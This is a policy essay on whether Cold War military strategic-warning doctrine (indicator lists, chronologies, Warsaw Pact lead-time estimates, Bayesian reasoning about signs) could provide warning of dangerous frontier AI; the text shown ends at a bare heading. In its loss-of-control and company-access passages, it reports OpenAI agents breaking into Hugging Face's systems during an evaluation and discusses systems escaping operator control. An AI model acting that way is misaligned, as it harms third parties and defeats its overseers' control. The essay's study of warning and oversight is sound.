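# Does strategic warning doctrine built for military mobilization fit frontier AI development?

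## What strategic warning is, and why it is being proposed for AI

Strategic warning is intelligence work that aims to alert a country's leaders to a serious threat early enough for them to act. The United States and its allies developed most of its methods in the first years of the Cold War, when they watched troops, trains and fuel for signs of a Soviet attack. Governments now also want warning of dangerous abilities in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Their best-developed warning practice was made to detect armies, and several analysts have proposed using it for AI. Whether it will work depends on how much of the method applies to warning in general rather than only to armies.

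The desire for advance warning about AI became urgent in 2026. In March, the US intelligence agencies called AI a "defining technology" in their annual threat assessment (Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026). In April, the American developer Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), this led to an urgent meeting on 7 April between the heads of banks, the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve. On 22 June, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced models might overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses within months (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*).

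American legislators had already heard a general warning. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms people, might bring the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). The warning was reasonable, but Mitre gave no developer or date, and it is hard to see how anyone could have acted on it right away.

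The proposals of 2026 aim at something more usable. In *After Mythos*, a May memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to write an indicators and warning framework for AI that would tie responses, such as stronger export controls, to the indicators in advance. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly had already drafted such a framework for the behaviour of AI systems themselves in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February. In August, Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, used an Oman Observer op-ed, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, to call for a weekly council of AI companies and intelligence officials.

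### The vocabulary

Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) set out most of the terms. Grabo had specialized in warning since 1949 and wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified text for other analysts. She defines an *indicator* as a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities, and an *indication* as evidence that the step is actually happening. For example, calling up reservists is an indicator, and a report that reservists in one border town received their papers last Tuesday is an indication. In the method called indications and warning, analysts list the indicators beforehand, watch for them, and judge what the observed ones mean together.

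Grabo concedes that *strategic warning* has no single accepted definition. Her 1987 monograph, *Warning Intelligence*, defines it most clearly, as any judgement that reaches decision-makers early enough for them to take countermeasures. *Tactical warning* is notice that an attack is under way, or so close that the attacker can no longer call back its forces. *A Watchman for All Seasons*, an article by Davis that the CIA later declassified, gives Arctic radar as the modern example of tactical warning and Paul Revere's ride as the best-publicized one.

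The difference between them is whether leaders can still act, which depends on lead time and response time rather than a fixed number of days. Lead time is the interval between a usable warning and the event, and response time is how long leaders need to put an effective measure in place. A month's notice is plenty for putting bombers on alert but nearly useless for a defence that takes a year to build.

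Grabo never formally defines *surprise*, but she consistently uses it for events that the side suffering them had thought unlikely. Pearl Harbor and the North Korean invasion of 1950 were surprises in this sense because intelligence officers and policymakers had not expected them, as their lack of preparation showed. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) extends the idea to technology. It counts as strategic any technological development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. Unlike the attack on Pearl Harbor, such a surprise may have no perpetrator.

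Warning analysts distinguish an adversary's *capability*, which is what its forces could do, from its *intention*, which is what it has decided or is likely to do. Field commanders traditionally plan against capability and refuse to guess at intention. Grabo thought this was sound for a commander but inadequate for a national intelligence service, which has to judge both. She also argued that the two are less separate than the commanders' rule implies. States rarely pay for a large build-up of combat power without expecting to use it, so an extraordinary build-up is often the best evidence of intention.

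In writing about AI, "capability" means a task that a model can perform, such as breaking into a network. A capability in this sense belongs to no adversary until somebody uses it, and we cannot infer an intention from it. This sense is easily confused with the military one.

Grabo treats it as an axiom that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. An ominous phrase deep in a long report does not count, because a busy official may have read only the first paragraph. By this standard, a published benchmark score or a safety document on a company's website is not a warning, however alarming its contents. Easterly's plan addresses this by having her council send its weekly assessment to one senior White House official with the authority to order further testing or an emergency response.

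Grabo's own writing could support either side of the argument over applying the method to AI. In 1987 she noted that policymakers had begun to expect warning of oil crises, drug trafficking and terrorism, but she considered these rather specialized subjects, mostly best left to their own experts. Fifteen years later, after the Soviet collapse and the attacks of 11 September 2001, she wrote that the targets had changed greatly but the analytic problems had hardly changed.

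### How the American warning institutions began

The attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 discredited the assumption that wars begin with a declaration or some other conventional notice. Warning institutions came later, with the first Soviet crises. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter of the history *The Next War*, traces the first shared list of warning signs to 1948. After the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, British analysts gave their American counterparts a checklist of signs that the Soviet Union might move against Berlin. The Americans expanded it to 112 indicators, and the British then cut it to 81. According to a story that may be apocryphal, President Truman asked during the Berlin Blockade that year who was keeping track of all these indications.

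For a while, no one in particular was responsible for strategic warning in the United States. In late 1949 the committee that linked the American intelligence agencies asked each of them to name two "Check List officers", who would follow the evidence and meet informally. Officials were still negotiating the charter of a proper Watch Committee when North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. By that autumn the committee formally existed, and it had to write a weekly report and alert the government to any communist intention to start a war. In 1954 it gained a full-time staff, the National Indications Center. The committee lasted until 1975, and a single National Intelligence Officer for Warning eventually took over direction of the national effort.

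According to Davis, the committee covered only preparations for offensive military action in the immediate future against the United States, its forces overseas or its allies. The CIA had pressed as early as 1952 for wider coverage that included economic, industrial and political signs, so the question of whether the method can be used outside military matters dates from the method's early years.

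In another early dispute, CIA officials pointed out in 1954 that the watchers needed to know what the United States and its allies were doing, as well as what the enemy was doing. Otherwise they would misread reactions to American moves and issue false warnings. The military chiefs were protective of their war plans, and the dispute went to the president. The watchers won access to information about American operations. A warning service for AI would also have to learn a great deal about its own side, but companies would hold most of the secrets.

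According to an official estimate from the same year, the system could give between 30 days' and six months' notice of a full-scale Soviet attack by land, sea and air if the Soviet Union mobilized first, that is, called up, supplied and moved the necessary forces. It added that by 1957 the notice might shrink to a few hours, or to whatever warning the radars gave. The long lead time came from the enemy's need to prepare, and analysts could only make use of it. Davis also acknowledged that there might be virtually no indicators before an attack by missiles alone.

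### From chips to release

To build a frontier model, a developer first buys or rents specialized chips, by the tens of thousands or more, and installs them in data centres. In training, those chips run for weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Staff then test the model. Developers choose the data and the amount of computing but do not program each ability, so they can be unsure what a model can do until they test it. Staff next use the model internally, and finally the company releases it to selected customers or to everyone.

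Outsiders can learn more about the start and end of this process than about the middle. Satellite images, planning applications and company accounts reveal a new data centre long before it opens, but they are better evidence of how much computing power a developer will have than of what its model will be able to do. Once the model is released, anyone with access can test it. Between those points, there is little evidence. Langan Riekhof and Lin hold that academic papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning of technologies in development, and that the hard part is sorting through it all. That seems right for AI research in general, but it is probably too optimistic for a particular training run at a leading American company, where the important details are trade secrets.

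People who want warning worry most about internal use. Companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them, according to IAPS's *Scaling Securely*, and Rosen and Covino add that some models may never be released. US government testers, at a Commerce Department centre then called CAISI, work through voluntary agreements with developers. Rosen and Covino observe that these agreements appear to cover only models intended for public release, which could leave out the most powerful ones.

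An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day review before deployment. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described the order as giving the government an "early look", with no compulsory licensing. The arrangements are hard to judge from outside. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the testing centre had been renamed CAISSI and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even if every company takes part, 30 days is about the minimum warning of a Soviet invasion given in the 1954 estimate, and the developer may have been using the model for weeks before the 30 days begin.

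### Three things a government might want warning of

People who call for "AI warning" do not all mean the same thing, and the method has different prospects depending on which they mean.

One is a rival country's AI. This is closest to the original problem, in which intelligence agencies try to uncover a foreign state's secrets. Rosen and Covino put Chinese AI seven to eight months behind the American frontier and want the agencies to track China's computing infrastructure, research and movement of skilled people. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already has cyber capabilities like those of the newest frontier models or is slightly less than a year away from them. That is a wide range for an estimate of China's present capabilities, and it suggests that even this familiar version of the problem has not been solved.

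A government may also want early notice of a capability that a company discovers inside its own borders. Mythos was such a case for Washington, though for Beijing it was a rival country's AI. In such cases the relevant knowledge is divided rather than hidden by an enemy. The developer knows what the model can do, and the intelligence agencies know who might want to misuse it. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that because private companies dominate the field, the United States cannot adequately identify or warn of new AI-enabled threats unless developers and agencies share data and analyse it jointly. Her main concern is chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where the relevant intelligence is highly classified and few people at the companies have clearance to read it.

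Harm can also come from an AI system's own behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write about loss of control, a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. Less severe incidents have already happened. Easterly describes a group of OpenAI agents that, during an evaluation in the summer of 2026, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. OpenAI did not realize for several days that its own agents were responsible, even though a developer can record what its agents do and rerun the test, advantages that no Cold War analyst had.

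Across all three, a method built for mobilization seems to fit frontier AI poorly in four ways. Private companies, not a government's armed forces, do most of the work analysts would have to watch. Progress is gradual and partly public, so there may be no abnormal build-up that stands out from peacetime routine. A dangerous capability can appear without any single hostile decision for analysts to detect. And outsiders may first learn of a new capability when the developer releases it, which leaves no time to prepare.

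## How indications analysis turns a military build-up into a warning

In indications analysis, analysts suppose that a particular enemy has decided on a particular kind of war and ask what it would have to do beforehand. Their answers become indicators, which collectors (the people who run agents, satellites and listening posts) use to decide what to look for. Compiling the results can take months, and the analysts then try to work out what the enemy has decided.

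### Drawing up the list

Analysts begin an indicator list by reasoning about what any attacker must do. Grabo wrote that it must at least supply its forces, alert or move them, and give the order to attack. Analysts then add what they know of the enemy's doctrine and its behaviour in its latest real crisis. Crises that ended in war are the most useful, because in other crises nobody can be sure which steps were preparations for war. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave American analysts some of their best post-war evidence on how the Soviet army mobilized and supplied itself, and they used it to refine their lists.

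Choosing the items is difficult. In *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an insider's account of the early American system, Patton asked which steps the Soviets could not skip in preparing for war, which they would probably take only after deciding on war, and what evidence analysts would accept that a step had happened. He also asked how to tell defensive precautions from preparations for an attack during a crisis, when a government that fears an attack may take many of the same steps as one planning to launch one.

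Patton wanted the lists to be specific. He planned separate ones for subjects as narrow as military medicine and the weather service, and others for particular observers. Embassy staff in Moscow, for example, might notice on their daily rounds that some subway stations had closed and that fire engines had left their usual stations. Together, these signs could confirm a suspicion that civil defence preparations had reached a late stage.

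He also sorted indicators into four stages, from the long-range build-up of forces to the last actions before an attack, hoping the stage would show how close war was. According to Grabo, most later lists dropped this idea because events did not follow the stages. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilized and moved to the border on 7–8 May. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May, but its commanders then took it back. By contrast, the Soviet army made all its preparations in a few days before it crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956.

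### From scattered reports to a judgement

Analysts use an indicator list to decide what to ask for next. When Patton's colleagues saw an apparent pattern of preparation, they alerted collectors to the major indicators still missing. When they saw only one major indicator, they asked for the others that should accompany it. In effect, they were testing the prediction that real preparation for war would produce those other indicators too.

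Most of the list will stay blank even in a real crisis. Grabo warned that a major national mobilization might involve only a small fraction of the listed steps, and that collectors would detect only a fraction of those. They were least likely to detect the final steps before an attack. So she did not believe that ticking off items could produce a warning, and she suspected that the lists were most useful to the people who compiled them, who had to study how the enemy would go to war.

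Grabo put more faith in the chronology, a running record of every odd event, rumour and troop movement. Analysts enter each item under the date it happened, not the date they heard of it, since a report may arrive months late. This can reveal that several seemingly unrelated preparations began in the same week, which suggests when the enemy's leaders made a decision. The record also includes moves by the analysts' own side that the enemy may be reacting to. Grabo thought the chronology was the most useful technique, but few analysts kept one because it took so much work.

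This evidence is weak on supplies. Without fuel and ammunition, an army on the border has no real capability, yet collectors seldom see much of either being moved. In many estimates, analysts simply assumed that supplies travelled with the troops. Grabo considered the completion date of a logistic build-up one of the hardest things for analysts to judge. They could therefore be much surer that a build-up was happening than of when the forces would be ready for use.

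This is one reason for her rule that warning is not a forecast of imminence. Analysts may be able to judge an attack probable weeks or months ahead without knowing the date. New indications may also decrease in the last week or two before a surprise attack, because the attacker has finished its visible preparations. An official who reads only the daily reports could then conclude that the threat is fading just when the attacker is ready.

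The method requires analysts to be suspicious. Patton wanted them to assume, as a working hypothesis, that the Soviets were looking for a good moment to start a war, and to consider every military exercise a possible rehearsal or deployment. The obvious drawback is false alarms, which are warnings of something that nobody was preparing and that does not happen. Patton thought that joint review by several agencies kept these in check, and Grabo wrote that experienced warning analysts had sometimes calmed a panic because they knew the facts better than anyone else. Both were defending their own profession, so their assurances deserve some caution.

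Patton's answer to uncertainty was to issue warnings in steps. Officials might first hear only that analysts were uneasy, then that war could be imminent if certain further events occurred, and finally that analysts were convinced an attack was coming. The Watch Committee normally met on Wednesday and distributed its weekly report on Friday. In an emergency, its conclusion sometimes reached the White House less than an hour after the call to meet.

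### Why mobilization suits the method

An indication's diagnostic value is how much more likely it is if the threat is real than if it is not. Suppose the odds that an enemy is preparing to attack are 1 to 1,000. If leaders are twice as likely to cancel foreign trips before a war as in ordinary times, a cancelled trip shifts the odds only to 1 to 500. If a mass call-up of reservists is 1,000 times as likely before a war, a call-up makes the odds even. Analysts can multiply the effects of several indications only if the indications are independent. In a crisis they often are not, because fear alone can lead a government to cancel trips, recall soldiers and stockpile food.

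Mobilization produces unusually diagnostic indications, partly because it is so expensive. *Warning of War in Europe* (1984), a secret estimate from the Director of Central Intelligence prepared jointly by the main US intelligence agencies, dealt with an attack on NATO by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The agencies thought the most diagnostic sign might be the "sheer magnitude" of the preparations, which would damage the Pact's economies and societies so badly that only the gravest situation could justify them. A government can easily bluff with a speech or a cancelled trip, but pulling workers out of factories does nearly as much economic damage when the mobilization is a bluff as when it is real.

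Mobilization is also physical and largely sequential. Reservists have to leave their jobs, travel to their units by rail or truck, and collect equipment before they can train. Each step leaves traces, and the order of the steps gives analysts some idea of what remains.

Hiding all this is difficult, though not always impossible. The agencies expected the Pact to disguise early preparations as exercises but judged that it could not conceal a full mobilization. Smaller operations could be easier to hide. In 1962, Grabo recalled, the Soviets sent thousands of troops, tanks and missile units to Cuba, and no rumour of their movement within the Soviet Union reached the West. American analysts noticed only because the force had to continue by sea.

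Finally, mobilization on this scale is rare. By 1984 the agencies had never seen the Pact make preparations of the size and duration that a war with NATO would need. A real mobilization would therefore have stood out from decades of routine activity, but nobody had tested the warning system on one.

### A worked example: a Warsaw Pact attack on NATO

The analysts posited an invasion of West Germany by several *fronts*, each a group of armies with its own aircraft. Working backwards from that, they found that the Pact was far from ready to launch one. Many of its units had too few soldiers in peacetime. An attack with three fronts would require more than 300,000 reservists in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and the Soviets would need well over 400,000 more to fill the formations in their own western districts. They would also have to set up wartime headquarters, secure the roads and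 railways, and prepare the public for war.

The Soviets could hardly do this alone, since their supply lines ran through Eastern Europe and their allies operated much of the transport. The list therefore included unusual meetings between Pact leaders. It also included changes at three formal levels of readiness, which the Pact could declare for its civilian economies as well as its armed forces. The table shows some of what the Director of Central Intelligence's estimate listed for each level.

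| Readiness level | Civilian indicators | Military indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | Authorities ready shelters and restrict travel and gatherings | Units recall soldiers from leave, return to barracks and take equipment out of storage |
| Threat of war | The military takes partial control of key transport; some officials and enterprises disperse | Ground units leave barracks for the field; aircraft move to dispersal airfields |
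| Full | Many public institutions close; the military takes full control of key transport | General mobilization begins; wartime command networks start up; more ships and submarines disperse |

Analysts needed to know in detail what was normal to recognize any of these as abnormal. They knew that Soviet training ran in two six-month cycles, and that between cycles one group of conscripts left and the next arrived. They also knew that exercises seldom called up many reservists and usually put only parts of a division in the field. A large headquarters exercise was therefore weak evidence of war, but several whole divisions in the field, filled out with reservists, would have been strong evidence.

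From 1984 the agencies also collected data on civilian factories that Western technicians could visit and that had plans to switch to war production. Although the Soviets had done nothing to hide their preparations, this indicator lost diagnostic value once Mikhail Gorbachev began to reform the Soviet economy later in the decade. The peacetime baseline was shifting, so a change in a factory's workforce or stockpiles might now mean only that it had a new product.

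The analysts did not expect to learn directly that the Warsaw Pact had decided on war. Its leaders would deliberate in secret, and even a well-placed informant would probably report a conditional decision, or perhaps a deliberate deception. The agencies would have to infer the decision from what the Pact's forces and factories did. There might not even be a single decision, because leaders would make many smaller ones and could reverse them until very late. The CIA's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984), a parallel version of the estimate, says that the final choice to attack might come only hours before the attack. In that case, no source could have supplied the date weeks earlier, because the leaders would not yet have chosen it.

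The estimate therefore separates two kinds of warning. *Warning of war* tells national leaders that a state or alliance intends war, or is on a course that substantially raises the risk of war and is taking steps to prepare. *Warning of attack* tells them that the adversary also intends to attack soon and, if possible, when, where and in what strength. The agencies concentrated on warning of war because they could usually give details of an attack only late in a crisis. In the CIA's version, they called this trading certainty for time.

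They were confident they would agree on the Pact's capabilities and readiness but doubted they would agree on its intentions in time. They also refused to tell leaders when to act. The system would report that the danger was growing, and the president and his allies would have to decide whether the evidence justified calling up their forces, which might itself make war more likely.

When the Director of Central Intelligence updated the estimate in September 1989, the agencies described four thresholds at which warning would become firmer:

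- A crisis or a rise in tension would provide a possible reason for war.
- Changes in civilian and economic life would show that the Soviets took the possibility seriously.
- The start of mobilization would be the clearest threshold. Analysts would need 24 to 48 hours to confirm its extent, after which the warning would be almost unambiguous.
- Final troop movements would make them highly confident that war was imminent, but perhaps only hours or a few days ahead.

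### How the expected lead time grew

In 1984 the agencies estimated how long the Pact would need to prepare attacks of different sizes. They gave a minimum, which assumed a desperate rush in which little went wrong, and a more realistic figure that allowed for breakdowns and bad weather. The last column below shows how much time NATO would have to respond after the first warning if the Pact prepared in the minimum time.

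| Attack | Minimum preparation | Realistic preparation | Time left for NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From peacetime positions | About 24 hours | Not estimated | Possibly none |
| Two fronts | 5–6 days | 7–10 days | 4 days or more |
| Three fronts | 8–9 days | 10–12 days | 7 days or more |
| Five fronts | 15 days | Up to 3 weeks | 13 days or more |

An attack from peacetime positions, or "standing start", was the hardest case for the method. Analysts would probably notice unusual activity within hours, but they might still be arguing about its meaning when the attack began. The agencies thought such an attack was unlikely, because the Pact would be attacking with poorly supplied divisions and without a proper command system. They considered all the crash timetables somewhat artificial, but noted that readers had come to treat them as the main conclusion.

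In the 1989 update, the agencies estimated that a three-front attack would take two to three weeks to prepare, up from 10 to 12 days, mainly because they better understood how undermanned Soviet units in Eastern Europe were. They also believed that Pact planners, impressed by NATO's improved defences, would want four fronts in the first wave, which would require weak divisions from the western Soviet Union. Such a division could assemble its reservists in about five days, but would need about 30 days before it was minimally capable of attacking and 45 before it could sustain an offensive. On this basis the agencies expected four to five weeks of warning.

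Gorbachev had announced that he would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The agencies estimated that after this withdrawal the Soviets would need 40 to 50 days to prepare a four-front attack, or 18 to 25 if they took the considerable risk of sending in untrained reservists. The National Intelligence Council's *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* (1990) described the 40 to 50 days as warning time and added that the political upheaval in Eastern Europe would probably lengthen it.

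A separate classified Pentagon study for the defense secretary came to a similar conclusion. *East Bloc Unable to Launch Quick Attack, Secret U.S. Study Finds*, published in the Los Angeles Times in November 1989, reported that the study estimated 33 to 44 days of warning in the most likely circumstances. The study treated as outdated the two scenarios that had led NATO to keep its forces at high readiness through the 1980s, an attack from a standing start and an attack after two weeks of mobilization.

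Part of this increase came from better knowledge rather than a change in the Pact. According to the Los Angeles Times, the agencies concluded that the Pact had been incapable of a quick, massive attack for several years. NATO had had more time than it realized, and had paid for readiness it may not have needed. An estimate of lead time depends on an estimate of what the other side must do first, which can be badly wrong even when thousands of analysts have studied the same armies for decades.

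Lead time also depended on NATO's own forces. The Pact needed long preparations because it expected strong resistance, so the agencies warned that if NATO cut its forces unilaterally, the Pact might need less preparation, which would give NATO less warning. The agencies also based all these figures on the assumption that the Pact would start from normal peacetime conditions and Western leaders would react quickly. They thought a gradual build-up over weeks or months was more likely, though. This would give analysts longer to watch, but the early steps would look like routine improvements or exercises, and less preparation would remain by the time the purpose was clear. In 1989 the agencies still expected the Pact to need another two to three weeks after widespread partial measures.

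### When the attacker does not need to mobilize

The agencies had recognized much earlier that the method would work poorly against a weapon that is always nearly ready. In the National Intelligence Estimate *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US* (1961), they saw "virtually no chance" of warning before the Soviets launched ballistic missiles from the ground. If the Soviets prepared about 500 bombers and tanker aircraft, they put the chances at better than even that analysts would notice in time to give some warning before the aircraft reached the American radar lines. If the Soviets used only 150 to 200 and kept the operation very secret, there would probably be no warning.

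The agencies expected dependable military indicators to become fewer and less accessible as missiles replaced bombers and Soviet forces stayed at higher readiness. They thought better collection would at most make up for the loss. Patton's colleagues had not managed to write a satisfactory list of indicators for missiles, but he hoped they could after watching the American armed forces operate their own.

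Analysts could still base a warning on the attacker's need to survive the war. Unless the Soviets could destroy the American retaliatory forces in a single strike, they would have to expect nuclear retaliation soon after attacking, so they would need to prepare their defences and means of recovery beforehand. Analysts might detect these preparations well in advance, but the evidence would be ambiguous, because a country that fears an attack makes the same preparations. The last steps before a launch would be much more specific evidence, but would probably come too late to be useful. It is doubtful that frontier AI offers even this limited warning, since a company about to release a model has no retaliation to prepare for.

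The political situation would also matter more. Analysts might become concerned before they saw any military preparation, because the Soviets were about to take a very risky diplomatic step or a local crisis was getting out of control. Such political evidence is weaker than a call-up of reservists, and the agencies admitted that misreading Soviet politics could lead analysts to dismiss real physical signs.

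Analysts therefore relied on a series of preliminary warnings, none of them conclusive. An early one might justify diplomacy, a partial military alert or a special effort to collect more intelligence, which could make the next warning firmer. The National Intelligence Estimate concluded that in most cases analysts could infer a possible intention to attack perhaps a few days or more beforehand, but could probably judge an attack likely only a few hours before it came, if at all.

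## The arguments for and against carrying the method over to AI

Cold War analysts kept trying to warn of missile attack, even though a missile force on permanent alert gave them little to observe and they expected to give little notice. People who want to adapt the method to AI can cite the analysts' persistence, and sceptics can cite the short notice they expected to give. The two sides disagree mostly about whether outsiders can observe anything in AI developers' work that is as informative as a mobilization.

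### Warning of things other than war

Warning officially covered more than war long before anyone proposed applying it to AI. The CIA's *Warning Course* (1983), an outline for training analysts, covered any threat to the United States, its people or its interests, and monitoring was no longer limited to communist countries. The outline defines warning as a judgement about harm, conveyed clearly to a decision-maker in time to deter, avoid, contain or cushion that harm. This definition does not require an enemy, so it could cover a judgement about a flood or a faulty AI model as well as one about the Soviet army.

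The CIA also took its standard of evidence from tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs. Analysts needed enough evidence to persuade a reasonable person to take prudent precautions, given the costs and the time available. That standard requires much less than proof that somebody has decided to attack, and it seems well suited to AI. For example, a bank could reasonably speed up its software repairs on evidence too weak to justify mobilizing an army.

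Grabo's remark that the analytic problems had hardly changed since the Cold War points the same way. She listed the errors she kept seeing:

- Officials and analysts underrate new threats that are improbable but very dangerous.
- As a result, agencies collect too little information about them.
- Collectors, analysts and agencies fail to pass on what they know.
- Nobody heeds the minority who turn out to be right.
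- The other side deceives them.

All of these could happen with AI. Some advocates go further and call AI a warning failure already in progress. They argue that test scores, forecasts and experiments on deceptive models are available now, much as intercepted messages were before Pearl Harbor, and that nobody has the job of combining them into one judgement about the threat. The complaint about scattered evidence is fair. But historians know which messages mattered in 1941 because the attack took place. Calling today's situation a failure assumes that a disaster will follow, when a warning service would still have to judge how likely that is.

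The argument from Grabo also has a gap. Her list describes mistakes that analysts and officials make, and they would probably make similar ones about AI. But the indicator list depends on how its target behaves. It assumes, as the CIA stated, that a nation's behaviour must eventually reveal its intentions and capabilities in ways others can observe. Each of the four mismatches is a reason to doubt that this holds for frontier AI.

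### Companies in place of armies

Intelligence services exist mainly to uncover the secrets of foreign governments, and analysts using the method assume that the party they are watching may be hostile. An American AI developer is a domestic company that wants to sell a product, and it is not hostile in the ordinary sense.

The difficulty shows up in the five questions Grabo recommended for judging whether a state will attack. Are its leaders committed to some objective? Could force achieve it? Does the necessary military capability exist, or is it being built? Have the other options run out? Is the risk tolerable? She thought an attack was likely if all five answers were a firm yes, and less likely if any answer was no. A leading AI developer is always committed to a more capable model, able to build one and willing to take the risk, so the answers to those three questions would be the same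 whether the next model was dangerous or only a slightly better chatbot.

The best reply is that a domestic company is far easier to question than an enemy. Grabo wrote that every espionage service's highest goal is to get inside the other side's decision-making, through a hidden microphone or an agent who can read the minutes. An American official can telephone the company, and Congress could pass a law requiring it to answer. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains is how much AI is speeding up AI research. They think developers are best placed to track this, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They also expect individual developers to be reluctant to share such figures, for fear of competitors and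 regulators. Successful warning would therefore depend more on laws and agreements than on analysts' skill.

Analysts would also have to decide how far to trust what companies publish. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from open sources, recommends that they treat developers' safety evaluations like any other interested party's account of itself. That is sound advice, but it can lead analysts to dismiss claims automatically. Grabo recalled that in 1965 and 1966 some American analysts dismissed North Vietnam's appeals to its own people to enlist and work longer hours as "mere propaganda", when the appeals were good evidence that it was mobilizing for the war in the South. Likewise, a company that calls its new model dangerous may be both advertising and telling the truth.

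The mismatch matters least for a rival country's AI. Chinese developers are companies too, but American agencies are allowed to spy on them, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts espionage first among the tactics a state might use against a rival's AI project. For capabilities inside American companies, legal access could make up for much of what the method lacks. Access would help less with the behaviour of AI systems themselves, because the developer may not know what its systems are doing either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an official who called OpenAI in the first few days would have learned nothing about the break-in.

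### Gradual progress, partly in public

Mobilization stands out because it differs from what armies do in peacetime. AI developers have no equivalent of peacetime, because they are always buying chips, hiring researchers and training models.

Grabo's colleagues dropped some very long-term preparations from their lists of warning indicators because a step such as starting a large submarine-building programme has only a doubtful connection with any particular war. Building a data centre is more like starting a submarine programme than calling up reservists. Grabo also looked for signs of urgency, such as cancelled exercises, shortened trips and abrupt changes of plan, because a slow build-up usually meant that a country was gaining strength without planning an early attack. Competing AI developers are nearly always in a hurry, so analysts can learn very little from their haste.

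Defenders of the method can answer that slow crises are normal. Grabo thought most crises took many months to build, and gradual progress at least gives officials time. The CIA taught that an early warning is usually ambiguous, but that officials can still choose from many measures at that stage and a mistake does little damage. By the time the evidence is clear, some of those measures are no longer available and the rest are more burdensome. Officials who wait that long might see the harm coming but still fail to prevent it.

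The CIA's way of grading errors would also help. Analysts were to ask which part of a warning had failed: the nature of the harm, its gravity, probability, timing, direction or duration. If they warn that criminals will use a new model to rob banks in March, and it happens in September, the warning is a near miss because only the timing was wrong. Officials who dismiss it as a false alarm will learn the wrong lesson.

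However, public evidence does not produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues found that even co-workers with similar backgrounds and the same evidence often disagree widely about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how risky it is. More data of the same kind may not do much to help them agree.

### What a sign is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a threat after analysts have seen a sign of it. They need the probability they began with, called the prior, and two rates: how often the sign appears when the threat is real, and how often it appears when there is no threat. The CIA's outline required analysts to master this kind of reasoning. The rule is:

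Probability after the sign = (prior × rate in real cases) ÷ [(prior × rate in real cases) + ((1 − prior) × rate in harmless cases)]

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose analysts study 1,000 tense periods between two countries, and in 20 of them one side is preparing to attack. The prior probability of an attack is then 2%. Mobilization occurs in 90% of the real cases, which is 18, and in 3% of the 980 harmless ones, which is about 29. So when analysts see a mobilization, the chance that an attack is coming is 18 in about 47, or 38%. An attack is still less likely than not, but a government would be unlikely to ignore the rise from 2%.

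Now suppose analysts study 1,000 occasions on which a developer might be within a year of a dangerous capability jump, and in 20 of them the developer is. The developer has a new data centre in 19 of those 20 cases (95%) and in 833 of the 980 harmless ones (85%). Seeing a new data centre therefore raises the probability of a jump only from 2% to 19 in 852, or about 2.2%. Analysts learn almost nothing from it, even though it is present in nearly every real case, more often than mobilization was before an attack.

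A sign is of little use if it also appears often in harmless cases. Grabo made the same point without the algebra when she told analysts to ask of any preparation, "how rare is it?" and to consider how often it had happened in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war.

Tracking more signs does not solve the problem. With these numbers, it would take about 31 independent signs as weak as the data centre to provide as much evidence as one mobilization. The signs would not be independent, since the same investment pays for the chips, the electricity and the staff. A dashboard showing 31 AI warnings could therefore look alarming but provide very little evidence.

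The absence of a data centre is somewhat more informative, lowering the probability from 2% to about 0.7% on the same assumptions. Evidence about computing power may therefore be more useful to outsiders for ruling a developer out than for raising an alarm. But Grabo cautioned that a negative finding counts only if collectors have looked in the right places, and DeepSeek's success with restricted hardware shows that a rival may need fewer chips than analysts assume.

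The example understates what analysts can learn from data centres. They are good evidence of which developers will be able to train very large models in a year or two, even though they are poor evidence that a dangerous model is close.

The need for indicators also depends on the prior. If general progress in AI meant that half of all leading developers were within a year of a dangerous capability, the data centre would raise the probability only from 50% to 53%, but officials would already have ample reason to act. The trend would provide the warning without any indicator. This may be the most important difference from the military case, where the prior was low and warning depended on noticing the exception.

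### No hostile decision to find

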